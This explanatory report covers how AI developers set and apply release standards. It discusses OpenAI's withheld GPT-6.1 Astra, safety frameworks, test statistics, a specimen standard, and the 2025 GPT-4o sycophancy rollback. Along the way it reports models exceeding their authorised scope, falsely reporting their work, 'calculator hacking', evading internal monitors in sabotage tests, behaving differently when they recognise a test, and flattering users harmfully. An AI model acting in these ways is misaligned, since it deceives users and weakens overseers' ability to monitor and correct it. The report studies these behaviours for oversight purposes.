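# Published standards for withholding an AI model or update, and how often developers apply them

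## What a release standard is and who decides

A release standard, or bar, is the set of conditions that an artificial intelligence (AI) model or update must meet before its developer releases it. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, said that it would not release its new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for keeping within its authorised scope and for reporting back to users on its work. A customer could reasonably ask what the bar requires and where OpenAI has written it down.

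Developers have made part of their release standards public since September 2023 by publishing safety frameworks, which are policies on severe risks that set out which capabilities require which safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found that twelve companies had such a framework by December 2025. The frameworks cover models that could help someone build a weapon at length, but have much less on models that exceed their instructions, which was the complaint about GPT-6.1 Astra.

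### From training to general release

A model first learns from very large collections of text and other data. It then learns to carry out tasks, largely through reinforcement learning, in which software grades the model's attempts and strengthens the behaviour that earned high grades. The trained model may still be far from public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages, with a safety review before a model moves from one to the next. In the research stage, the company trains and tests the model in sandboxes, which are computing environments that restrict what it can reach. In internal deployment, employees use the model for practical work. In external deployment, people and organisations outside the company can use it, sometimes starting with a limited release to selected users before general release.

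During training, OpenAI is less certain how a model will behave, so it relies on isolation and monitoring. As the model gains wider access, protection depends more on its alignment, meaning whether it acts as the people responsible for it intend.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 shortly before it held back GPT-6.1, reached users in stages. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) mentions an alignment evaluation that could block internal use of Astra and similar models. OpenAI gave the model to its staff weeks before launch. The Next Web (2026) reported that a limited group of organisations got access first at launch, and paying ChatGPT users got it within days.

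The staff of a developer that refuses release at the last stage may therefore still be using the model. A standard can also take effect well before a model is ready for release. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for deployment while it strengthened its research environments.

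Developers also update models that are already in use by training them further, adding features, or allowing fine-tuning, in which customers adapt a model with their own data. Unlike with a new model, the developer can usually return to the earlier version. An update may also skip the tests that a new model has to go through. OpenAI's main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), sets requirements that apply once a model reaches a capability threshold, which is a described level of dangerous ability. The framework covers an update only if it might plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. Incremental updates count when they bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability. METR quotes similar conditions from Google DeepMind and Amazon. An update that made a chatbot more flattering or less truthful without making it more capable would meet none of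 these conditions.

### Withholding, delay, limited release and rollback

Withholding means deciding not to release a finished or nearly finished model or update, either permanently or until something changes. In a delay, the developer still intends to release but waits until tests or safeguards are complete. For example, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against cyberattacks. OpenAI then planned a limited release of the model's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, starting with a small group of testers.

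In a rollback, the developer withdraws an update that users already have and restores the earlier version. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a similar clause in a 2025 version of its safety policy. If interim measures could not contain a model's risk, the company would "de-deploy" it and replace it with a less capable model.

News reports often use these terms interchangeably. Gizchina's *OpenAI Drops GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Plans Over Safety Concerns* (2026) uses "drops" in the headline and "delayed" in the summary for the same decision. CBS News wrote that OpenAI had chosen not to release the model. By November OpenAI was citing GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of holding models back "when we need more time", which is closer to a delay, though without a date. The difference matters when counting how often standards have been applied, because withholding a model shows that the developer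 would go without the product, at least for a while, and postponing a launch shows only that a standard delayed it.

### Standards on capability and standards on behaviour

A developer can withhold a model because it is too capable or because it behaves badly. The two problems have different tests and fixes.

A capability standard takes effect when a model can do something dangerous and its safeguards are too weak. Safeguards include training the model to refuse harmful requests, classifiers (programs that screen inputs and outputs), monitoring, and limits on who gets access. In biology and chemistry, for example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold if it could give someone with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known threat. A model can cross this threshold while working as intended. Under its rule, OpenAI will not deploy such a model until safeguards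 "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk of severe harm. The company can meet this requirement by improving the safeguards or narrowing access, without reducing the model's abilities. A higher threshold, "Critical", covers abilities that open a qualitatively new route to severe harm. At that level, the requirement also applies during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release.

A behaviour standard concerns what a model tends to do with its abilities. The model may misreport its work, take actions the user never authorised (a scope violation), or be unreliable at tasks it should be able to do. Limiting access helps less here because these faults appear in ordinary customers' everyday work, and fixing them usually requires more training. Numerical standards for behaviour are rare in the published frameworks, but xAI, the developer of Grok, had one in the version that METR compared.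 The company would deploy a model only if its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK was below 50%. This standard is lenient, since a model could be dishonest in 49 cases out of 100 and still pass, but an outsider can tell whether a given result meets it.

The two kinds of standard overlap in very capable models. The more a model can do, the more damage it could cause by overstepping, so OpenAI counts good behaviour among the safeguards. The Preparedness Framework lists several arguments that could justify deploying a model with High capability, including evidence that the model consistently follows instructions, even vague ones, and evidence that it applies human values in unfamiliar settings. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI set out to guard against both malicious users and harmful actions by the model that nobody had asked for. This scheme covers behaviour only where it could lead to severe harm,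 so it excludes cases such as a coding agent that deletes the wrong folder and then reports success.

### Why the frameworks concentrate on capability

OpenAI drew that boundary on purpose. By its definition, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic losses run to hundreds of billions of dollars. It then tracks a capability under the framework only if the risk meets five criteria:

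- There is a plausible causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Evaluations can measure the capability.
- The harm would reach the severe level.
- The outcome is new, in that nobody could bring it about in the same way with existing tools, such as those of 2021.
- The harm would be immediate, or there would be no feasible way to remedy it.

Everyday misbehaviour does not meet the severity criterion, and often does not meet the last one either. A false report about a finished task seldom causes severe harm, and the user can often correct it. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in 2025 on similar grounds and now handles it through other policies. The company states that its wider safety work also covers many harms below the severe level, so a risk left out of the framework may still be addressed, but the framework's thresholds, reports and promises of publication do not apply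 to it.

METR introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023 to keep the risks of the most advanced models at an acceptable level. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies committed to publishing such policies. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison set capability thresholds. They most often address help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Under California law, large developers must publish how they define thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

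Capability is also easier than behavior to test against a fixed threshold. An evaluator can count how many known software flaws a model can exploit, but whether an agent overstepped depends on what the user meant. Correcting one behavioral fault can also make another worse. Jain described such a trade-off to explain the GPT-6.1 Astra decision, saying that a model that keeps strictly within scope may give up too easily when a task becomes difficult.

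Developers publish documents about how their models should behave, but these documents can set goals without setting requirements for release. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, describes how the company wants its models to act. When OpenAI revised it in October 2026, the company said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. Those models were already on the market, so full agreement with the Model Spec cannot have been a condition of their release.

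### Who makes the decision

At a large developer, the release decision usually involves several groups. Evaluation teams test the model and write up the results. A safety advisory group of senior staff reviews the results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or another executive decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

Under OpenAI's written procedure, staff run automated evaluations with preset indicative score levels before deployment and collect the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from across the company, reads the report. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or ask for a deeper study, such as trials with outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, describes each way severe harm could occur, the safeguards against it, how well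 they work and how much risk remains. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or different conditions of release.

All of this is advice, and the chief executive or a designee makes every final decision, including whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the advisory group's members and chair. It can decide without the group's participation, and the framework specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports, and only the board can reverse a decision, but a launch does not need the board's consent. In November 2026 OpenAI wrote that its determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which leaves unclear whether the group sees every one.

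Executives mostly make the decision at other companies too, though their titles vary. In the frameworks that METR compared, Microsoft's executive officers or their delegates approve deployment, Amazon's senior leadership makes the go/no-go decision, and Cohere's chief executive delegates the final decision to the chief scientist. Naver, a South Korean internet company, leaves the final decision to its board or a risk management committee.

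How far a standard binds these people depends on its wording. The phrase "sufficiently minimize", for example, sets no numerical limit. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, objects that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European rules, is firmer about what happens if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. In that case, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless further measures reduce the risk. The company also commits to documenting why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions might invalidate that reasoning.

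OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. This is reasonable because tests can miss a dangerous ability, and OpenAI reports that it has treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they had crossed it. However, two careful people could reach opposite decisions from the same results and both comply with the policy.

### What a system card records

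A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and safeguards. OpenAI said when it revised its Preparedness Framework that it would keep publishing its findings with each frontier model release. For major deployments, OpenAI commits in the framework to publishing the scope of the testing, the capability results in each tracked area, and its reasons for deploying, though it may redact or summarise these to protect safety or intellectual property.

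Much of a card compares the new model with the previous one. In the card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A card can also disclose regressions, which are results on which the new model does worse. On the day it released Astra, OpenAI reported that the model had become harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. When testers instructed Astra to evade OpenAI's internal monitors during certain sabotage tasks, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI's summary explains why the company still considered Astra better aligned overall, but it gives no figure for how far monitorability would have had to fall to stop the launch.

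OpenAI promises to publish only about models it deploys, so it need not release a system card for a model that never ships or mention versions that failed before a successful launch. It can also keep the advisory group's recommendation private. OpenAI records the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees may request a summary, but the framework doesn't give customers that right. The Wall Street Journal published the first public account of the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra.

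## What a written bar for withholding a model has to specify

A release standard is checkable if an outsider with the test results could work out whether the model passed. OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" rule is not checkable. A checkable standard has to specify at least nine things. The table gives a vague and a checkable wording for each, using an invented standard on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

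| Point | Vague wording | Checkable wording |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | "Our most advanced models" | "Every new model, update and fine-tuned variant, before staff use it for practical work" |
| Measure | "Offensive cyber ability" | "The share of 60 private hacking exercises that the model solves without human help" |
| Pass mark | "No significant increase in risk" | "Under 20%, and no more than 5 points above the current model" |
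| Evidence | "After extensive testing" | "Ten attempts at each exercise, with the upper end of the 95% confidence interval under the mark" |
| Safeguards | "With appropriate mitigations" | "A model over the mark may go only to verified security firms, and only if hired attackers fail to bypass its filters in 1,000 hours" |
| Decision | "Leadership reviews the risks" | "The head of safety decides, and only a board vote can overturn a refusal" |
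| Exceptions | "Barring unusual circumstances" | "A rival's release changes nothing unless the board first amends the mark in public" |
| After a failure | "We will respond appropriately" | "No release until a changed version passes on new exercises" |
| Publication | "We value transparency" | "The company publishes the score on release day, or within 30 days of a refusal" |

A checkable standard is not necessarily a strict one, as with xAI's 50% limit on dishonesty.

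### Coverage, measurement and the pass mark

A standard needs to cover more than new models, because a model can become more dangerous without further training if its developer connects it to a browser or a company's email. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers' own policies, lists events that trigger at least a light round of testing, including a doubling of effective compute (roughly, training effort adjusted for better methods), the end of each later training phase, access for new teams, new tools, and use of the model to run significant internal operations. It calls for a full assessment before launch and after any material change to the model's abilities, tendencies or configuration.

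Evaluators need more than the name of a behaviour to count it consistently. If a user asks an agent to fix one bug and it also fixes a second, some graders would record a scope violation and others would call it good work. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how testers try to provoke the harm, how graders score the replies, which threat the test represents and how the testers choose their samples. A developer can change the rate by changing any of these, even if the model stays the same, so the standard has to specify them.

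A written bar also has to specify the unit for counting failures, such as prompts or responses. Anthropic reported that Claude 2 gave a response worse than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 harmful prompts. Its testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the company did not report how many of those responses were harmful. As Kaur notes, readers therefore cannot calculate the rate per response, even though responses are what users receive.

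The pass mark can be absolute, such as a failure rate below 1%, or relative to the model now in use. A relative mark is easier to choose because the developer doesn't have to decide how much failure is tolerable, but it allows small declines to add up. If each new model may be half a point worse than the last, the fourth successor can be two points worse than the original and still pass.

METR's template includes a relative test for "similarly safe or safer" models. A new model qualifies if it brings no new risk scenarios, scores no higher on capability tests than a reference model "within a negligible margin of error", and has no other known change that would materially raise the risk. It then gets less outside testing and less public reporting. The reference model can be any that went on sale before 10 July 2025, if the developer knows enough about it and has no reason to think its risks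 unacceptable. A new model could therefore qualify by matching one that never went through the full assessment. Adding an absolute limit to the relative test would close that gap.

### How much evidence a pass requires

If testers give an agent 300 tasks and see no failures, they can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 1%. An agent that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of completing all 300 tasks without a failure. For n tasks without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n at the same confidence. Kaur calculates that a developer needs 299 clean trials to support a limit of 1%, 2,995 for 0.1% and almost 30,000 for 0.01%. Even a limit of 1% may be too weak for a popular product, because an agent that carries out a million tasks a day could fail nearly 10,000 times and stay within it.

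Comparing two models takes more data. Say the current model oversteps its authority in 10 of 500 tasks (2%) and the candidate in 15 of 500 (3%). The usual test divides the difference by the random variation to be expected if the two models were equally good. The average rate is 2.5%, so

z = 0.01 / √(2 × 0.025 × 0.975 / 500) ≈ 1.0

Statisticians normally want a z of at least 1.96 before they treat a difference as more than chance. Two equally good models would show a gap this large in nearly a third of such comparisons, so the developer can't tell whether the candidate is worse. If the rates stayed the same but each model ran 5,000 tasks, z would be about 3.2, and chance would produce the gap in only about one in 700 comparisons.

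A developer can exploit a bar that only requires the new model not to be "significantly worse" than the old one, because a smaller test makes a pass more likely. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) mentions a better method, non-inferiority testing, in which the developer has to show that the new model is not worse by more than a set margin. A smaller test then makes it harder to pass, because it leaves more uncertainty about the true difference. If both models overstep in 2% of 500 tasks, the true rate could still have risen by almost 1.5 percentage points, at 95% confidence. With 5,000 tasks each, the possible rise shrinks to about half a point.

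All these figures assume independent tasks. Test writers often produce many variations on one template, and a model that fails one variation will probably fail others. The usual correction, which Kaur applies to AI tests, divides the number of tasks by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of related tasks in a group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 300 tasks carry about as much information as 158 independent ones. A run with no failures then supports an upper limit on the failure rate of about 1.9%, instead of 1%.

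Human attackers who probe a model for weaknesses raise a similar problem. An expert who tries a hundred prompts, adjusting each one based on the last reply, has run only one trial. To judge how much a failed attack shows, the developer also has to have the same attackers test a model that it knows has the dangerous ability. If they can't bring out the ability there either, their failure on the new model is little evidence that the new model lacks it.

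The amount of evidence to require depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur describes a regulator who considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator initially thinks a model's harm rate is equally likely to be at some feared level or at half that level. If the feared level is 1%, 915 trials without harm are enough to justify release, but if it is 0.01%, the regulator needs 92,097. Ordinary test sets contain a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, so a bar for rare, catastrophic harms has to specify other evidence as well.

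### Safeguards, authority and the response to a failure

A developer can test a model with or without its filters and monitoring. Results with these safeguards in place are closer to what customers will experience, while results for the bare model show what could happen if someone bypassed the filters or stole the model, and they stay valid if the company later relaxes the filters. A standard should specify which result must meet the threshold and require the developer to report both. It should also set a test for the safeguards. In one version of METR's template, a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon may be released only if thousands of hours of attacks have failed to find a universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that gets past the safeguards.

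A standard should name one person who decides whether the model passed, and specify who can overrule a pass and who can overrule a refusal. Overruling a refusal should be harder, because commercial pressure mostly favours release. According to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to base go/no-go decisions on whether the risks are acceptable, and to assign responsibility for those risks. METR's template makes an executive responsible for a risk and has a separate manager, who has no responsibility for the product, monitor it.

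Exceptions can override the document's other requirements. OpenAI, for example, may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Such a clause is checkable if it states what evidence of the rival's release is enough, who can invoke the exception, and how far the requirements can be relaxed.

After a failure, a developer following METR's template "will not proceed" until further safeguards make the risk acceptable, and must then repeat the assessment. If the model is already on sale, the developer restricts, withdraws or recalls it. The template does not limit the number of attempts, and each one is another chance to pass by luck. If a model that ought to fail has a 5% chance of passing, and its developer tests ten slightly different versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. A standard can reduce this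 problem by requiring developers to use new tasks for each attempt and publish the number of attempts.

Because publication deadlines usually run from the launch, a standard needs a separate one for refusals.

### Why test results may not predict use

A clean test result supports a claim about tasks like those in the test, but real users may ask for different things. Kaur compared the wording of two well-known sets of harmful prompts with that of 9,089 real chatbot queries. Prompts within a set had an average similarity of about 0.18 to each other and about 0.06 to the real queries. Attackers' prompts might be closer to the test sets than ordinary queries are, but there is no large public collection of attackers' prompts to check.

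Tests also lose value with age. Questions leak into training data, and a model can then score well from memory. A test saturates when nearly every model gets top marks, and it then can't separate a safer model from a less safe one. Models can now often recognise a test, and may behave better during it.

OpenAI has tried to reduce these problems by testing new models on real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut conversations off after a user's message and had a candidate model write the next reply. Another model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. The researchers used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release.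 For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts before seeing the real rates, although they had updated the method after the model's launch.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares its simulation with the difficult prompts OpenAI uses for launch decisions, which had made earlier models misbehave. Among kinds of forbidden content whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall 92% of the time. The difficult prompts did so 54% of the time, barely better than chance. A passing score on those prompts would therefore have given OpenAI little evidence about whether users would see more or less of the problem.

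The simulated rates were also fairly close to the real ones. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 7. For GPT-5.4, however, the method did no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. Many of the rates had barely changed. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

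The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Under a limit of 10 per 100,000, the model would have passed based on the forecast and then exceeded the limit more than threefold. The researchers traced most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and live environments, which they expect engineers can fix.

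A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read transcripts and judged whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. This shows that a model can recognise the tests when asked, but not that it does so unprompted. In traditional alignment tests, though, GPT-5.2 reasoned about the oversight process in 62% to 76% of cases, compared with 0.12% in real use. A good score on such a test may therefore partly reflect the model's response to being watched.

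OpenAI does not expect simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, so it cannot replace targeted tests for rare, severe harms. The main study also left out business customers and coding agents, where scope violations matter most. An agent acts on files and live services, and letting an unreleased model act on the real ones could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. In a further experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, a second model imitated the responses of those files and services. A judge model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Developers could therefore run a realistic test for scope violations, but an outsider without access to such sessions could not repeat it.

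### The case against fixed pass marks

Once a developer uses a score to decide whether to release a product, its staff have a reason to train the model towards that score. The model may then improve on the test without improving at anything else. Private tests and new tasks slow this down, but employees can still learn what kind of task to expect.

Many tests are also too immature to support a hard limit. In the announcement *New Report*, NIST, the US standards agency, warns that common ways of analysing AI benchmarks may rest on unstated assumptions or misjudge the uncertainty. A limit written into policy today could remain there after people lose confidence in the test behind it. METR has moved its own template away from fixed limits. The changelog in the August edition of its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) records that METR dropped a requirement to define acceptable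 risk in advance, following a change in the EU code. In the November edition, METR notes that developers still have to define a process for deciding.

Novel faults are harder to cover, because developers can't set a pass mark for a behaviour nobody has seen. Calculator hacking, for example, first appeared with GPT-5.1, so a bar written earlier could have listed every known kind of dishonesty and still not covered it.

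A written bar can set a limit on the chance of meeting a new kind of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method also used to estimate, from the animals seen so far, the chance that the next one belongs to an unseen species. Testers record each new type of failure and calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next task will reveal another. They can check this limit after every task and stop once it is low enough, without weakening the statistical guarantee. A developer could state in its standard how low the limit must be before testing stops.

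The method requires a large number of test sessions. Li and colleagues needed an average of 3,045 to bring the limit below 10% on a set of real coding sessions with 538 types of failure. The method also treats a deleted database the same as a trivial slip, so a low result gives no assurance about a rare fault that does enormous damage.

Developers need judgement to deal with such faults, but a written rule can govern how they use it. The rule might let the head of safety refuse a model for any reason, provided that they record the reason and the evidence within a week. It might also require a board vote and a public explanation before the release of a model that missed a pass mark. An outsider could then check whether the named person made the judgement on time and gave reasons, though not whether it was right. Customers could also see whether exceptions were frequent and judge how far to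 rely on the pass mark.

Kaur recommends that developers register their harm categories, detectable failure rates and decision criteria before the release decision, as drug companies do for clinical trials. A company that chooses its criteria after seeing the results can nearly always find some that the model passes. The objections to fixed pass marks are good reasons to revise them often and to let developers withhold a model on other grounds, but they don't justify leaving the criteria unwritten until the results are in.

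### METR's template and the safety case

METR wrote its template mainly to fit the EU code. It warns that the template does not represent its recommendations and that it does not believe the measures reduce risks to acceptable levels. Still, parts of the template are more precise than much of what developers publish. One threshold for cyberattacks applies when a model has a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. Another threshold applies when a model makes machine-learning researchers more than twice as fast.

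The wording is less specific about what must happen once a model crosses the cyberattack threshold. Before releasing the model, the developer must check the identity of users who want the advanced abilities, monitor for misuse, and make a "best-effort" attempt at refusal training and filtering. The developer then uses a "structured decision-making process" with appropriate safety margins to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An outsider could tell whether a model had crossed the threshold but not whether it should have been withheld. The template lists poor reliability and deception as things to consider when assessing large-scale risks, but it sets no passing standard for either in everyday work.

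A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular model is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its writers divide a main claim, such as "this agent will not sabotage the company's research", into smaller claims and attach evidence to each. They can combine test results with facts about monitoring and access, which suits risks too rare to measure directly. METR's template includes both approaches. Under the template, the developer must write a safety case and get it approved by a governance board and an outside organisation before staff use a model that could automate much of AI research.

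The weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it for a model it already wants to release. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* has a simple example in which an organisation accepts a system because its estimated risk score is 0.18 and the limit is 0.25, but the example gives no margin of error. If the true score could plausibly be 0.30, the estimate does not justify accepting the system, so a reviewer would need to know how the organisation calculated it.

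In September 2026, OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, The Indian Express reported. The statement came with guidelines for reinforcement learning, which also recommend blocking thresholds for models that recognise tests. The guidelines do not cover release. A developer that wanted to use safety cases for release decisions now could keep pass marks for common, measurable faults and require a safety case for rare and severe ones, with a named outside reviewer who can reject it.

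### A specimen bar

The following standard is for a coding agent from an imaginary company. The limits are illustrative.

1. Coverage. This standard applies to every new coding model, every update or fine-tuned variant, and every change to a model's standing instructions or tools. A model must pass before employees use it for practical work and again before customers do.
2. Test. The evaluation team gives the candidate and the current model the same 5,000 tasks, each from a different project. It picks them at random from the past 60 days' work of customers who have agreed to this. Simulated tools replace live systems. Nobody who trains the candidate may see the tasks.
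3. Counting. A scope violation is an action that changes, deletes or discloses something the user did not authorise the agent to touch. A false report is a claim about the work that the log contradicts. Two people who do not know which model did the task review every case that the automatic grader flags and 500 that it does not.
4. Pass mark. The candidate may commit scope violations in at most 83 tasks and make false reports in at most 38. The true rates are then below 2% and 1%, with 95% confidence. The team must also show, with the same confidence, that neither rate is more than half a point above the current model's. A single action that would have destroyed data beyond recovery is a failure.
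5. Safeguards. The pass mark applies to the model with the filters and permission requests that customers will get. The team repeats the test without them and reports both results. Removing a safeguard later counts as an update.
6. New faults. The head of safety may refuse a model for a fault that this standard does not mention, and must describe the fault in writing within five working days.
7. Decision. The head of safety decides whether the model has passed. The chief executive may hold back a model that passed. Only the board's safety committee may release one that failed or that the head of safety refused, by a recorded vote.
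8. Exceptions. A rival's release, a launch date or a sales contract is not grounds for an exception. An urgent security fix may go out before the test if the team completes the test within 14 days.
9. Failure. Nobody may use a failed model for practical work, inside or outside the company. The developer may change it and try again on new tasks. If customers already have the model, the company restores the last version that passed within 48 hours.
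10. Publication. On release day the company publishes the results, the number of tasks and the number of earlier failed attempts. Within 30 days of a refusal, it publishes the date, the type of model and the clause that led to the refusal. Each January it lists the past year's refusals and exceptions, or states that there were none.

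## OpenAI in 2025: a withdrawn GPT-4o update and a delayed open-weight model

OpenAI had no launch test for flattery in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version praised users so lavishly that the company withdrew it within days. In July, OpenAI postponed a model that anyone would be able to download, to run more safety tests. It had thresholds for that model but published only part of them.

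### How the GPT-4o update passed its checks

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, reported that about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May. The April update combined several changes, including better use of the chatbot's memory, fresher data, and a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

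OpenAI had checked the update in four ways before launch:

- **Offline tests** used fixed sets of prompts to measure maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the launch tests measured sycophancy.
- **Safety tests** could block a launch, but they mostly looked for direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination (invented facts) and deception, mainly to follow its progress over time.
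- **A/B tests** gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it.
- **Expert testers** talked to the model at length in what staff call "vibe checks". Some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

The GPT-4o update did well in OpenAI's evaluations and A/B tests, but some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later called this decision "the wrong call".

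It is unclear how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI wrote that hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the team discussed the problem without recording it as a test finding. In that case, OpenAI lacked a reliable way to get such concerns to the people making the decision.

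The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' ratings and then judged it partly on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to please people would score well even if its answers were poor. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users of the update were also more likely to return daily, but they may have returned because the model flattered them.

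Rare harm is also hard to detect in a small trial. After GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a trial with 10,000 users would include about seven such people, and they might well give the model a thumbs-up rating.

OpenAI could have postponed the launch long enough to measure what was troubling its testers. Its Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The decision to launch was easier to defend at the time than afterward, because "slightly off" does not describe a fault that an engineer can reproduce, and a company that stopped every update on such grounds would seldom release one.

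### A rollback to another sycophantic version

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, the company had concluded from complaints and internal data that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

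The restored version dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering and annoying. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company did not restore an earlier version because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in maths, science and coding.

The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. The April update was in use for only a few days, so it cannot account for most of these cases. Rolling it back protected users only to the extent that the restored March version was safer, and OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy when it released that version either.

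### What became of the promise

In its first account, OpenAI promised to adjust its training and system prompts, broaden its evaluations and let more users test models before launch. It went further in the second, promising to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as "blocking concerns" in its safety review. It committed to stopping a launch if indirect measurements or qualitative signals pointed to a problem, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process and to explain the known limitations of even small updates.

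OpenAI has acted on some of these promises. In the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI listed reduced sycophancy among the model's main advances. The main GPT-5 model did nearly three times better than the latest GPT-4o on a fixed set of test messages. In early trials, sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users.

In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its standard safety tests for future releases. An addendum to the GPT-5 system card compared that month's update with the version it replaced. In August 2026, OpenAI also published safety results with an update to GPT-5.6. Customers therefore get more information about some updates than they did in April 2025.

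OpenAI does not seem to have turned its promise to block a launch on qualitative evidence into a published rule. Its Preparedness Framework does not cover everyday misbehaviour, and its Model Spec sets goals for behaviour. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 describes tests meant to ensure that the model's behaviour "meets our safety bar", but that phrase does not define a passing score.

As worded in May 2025, the promise is also hard to check. OpenAI did not specify whose doubts would count, how serious they had to be or who would weigh them. It did not promise to disclose the launches it blocked, so customers might not know how often it has since overruled uneasy testers or deferred to them.

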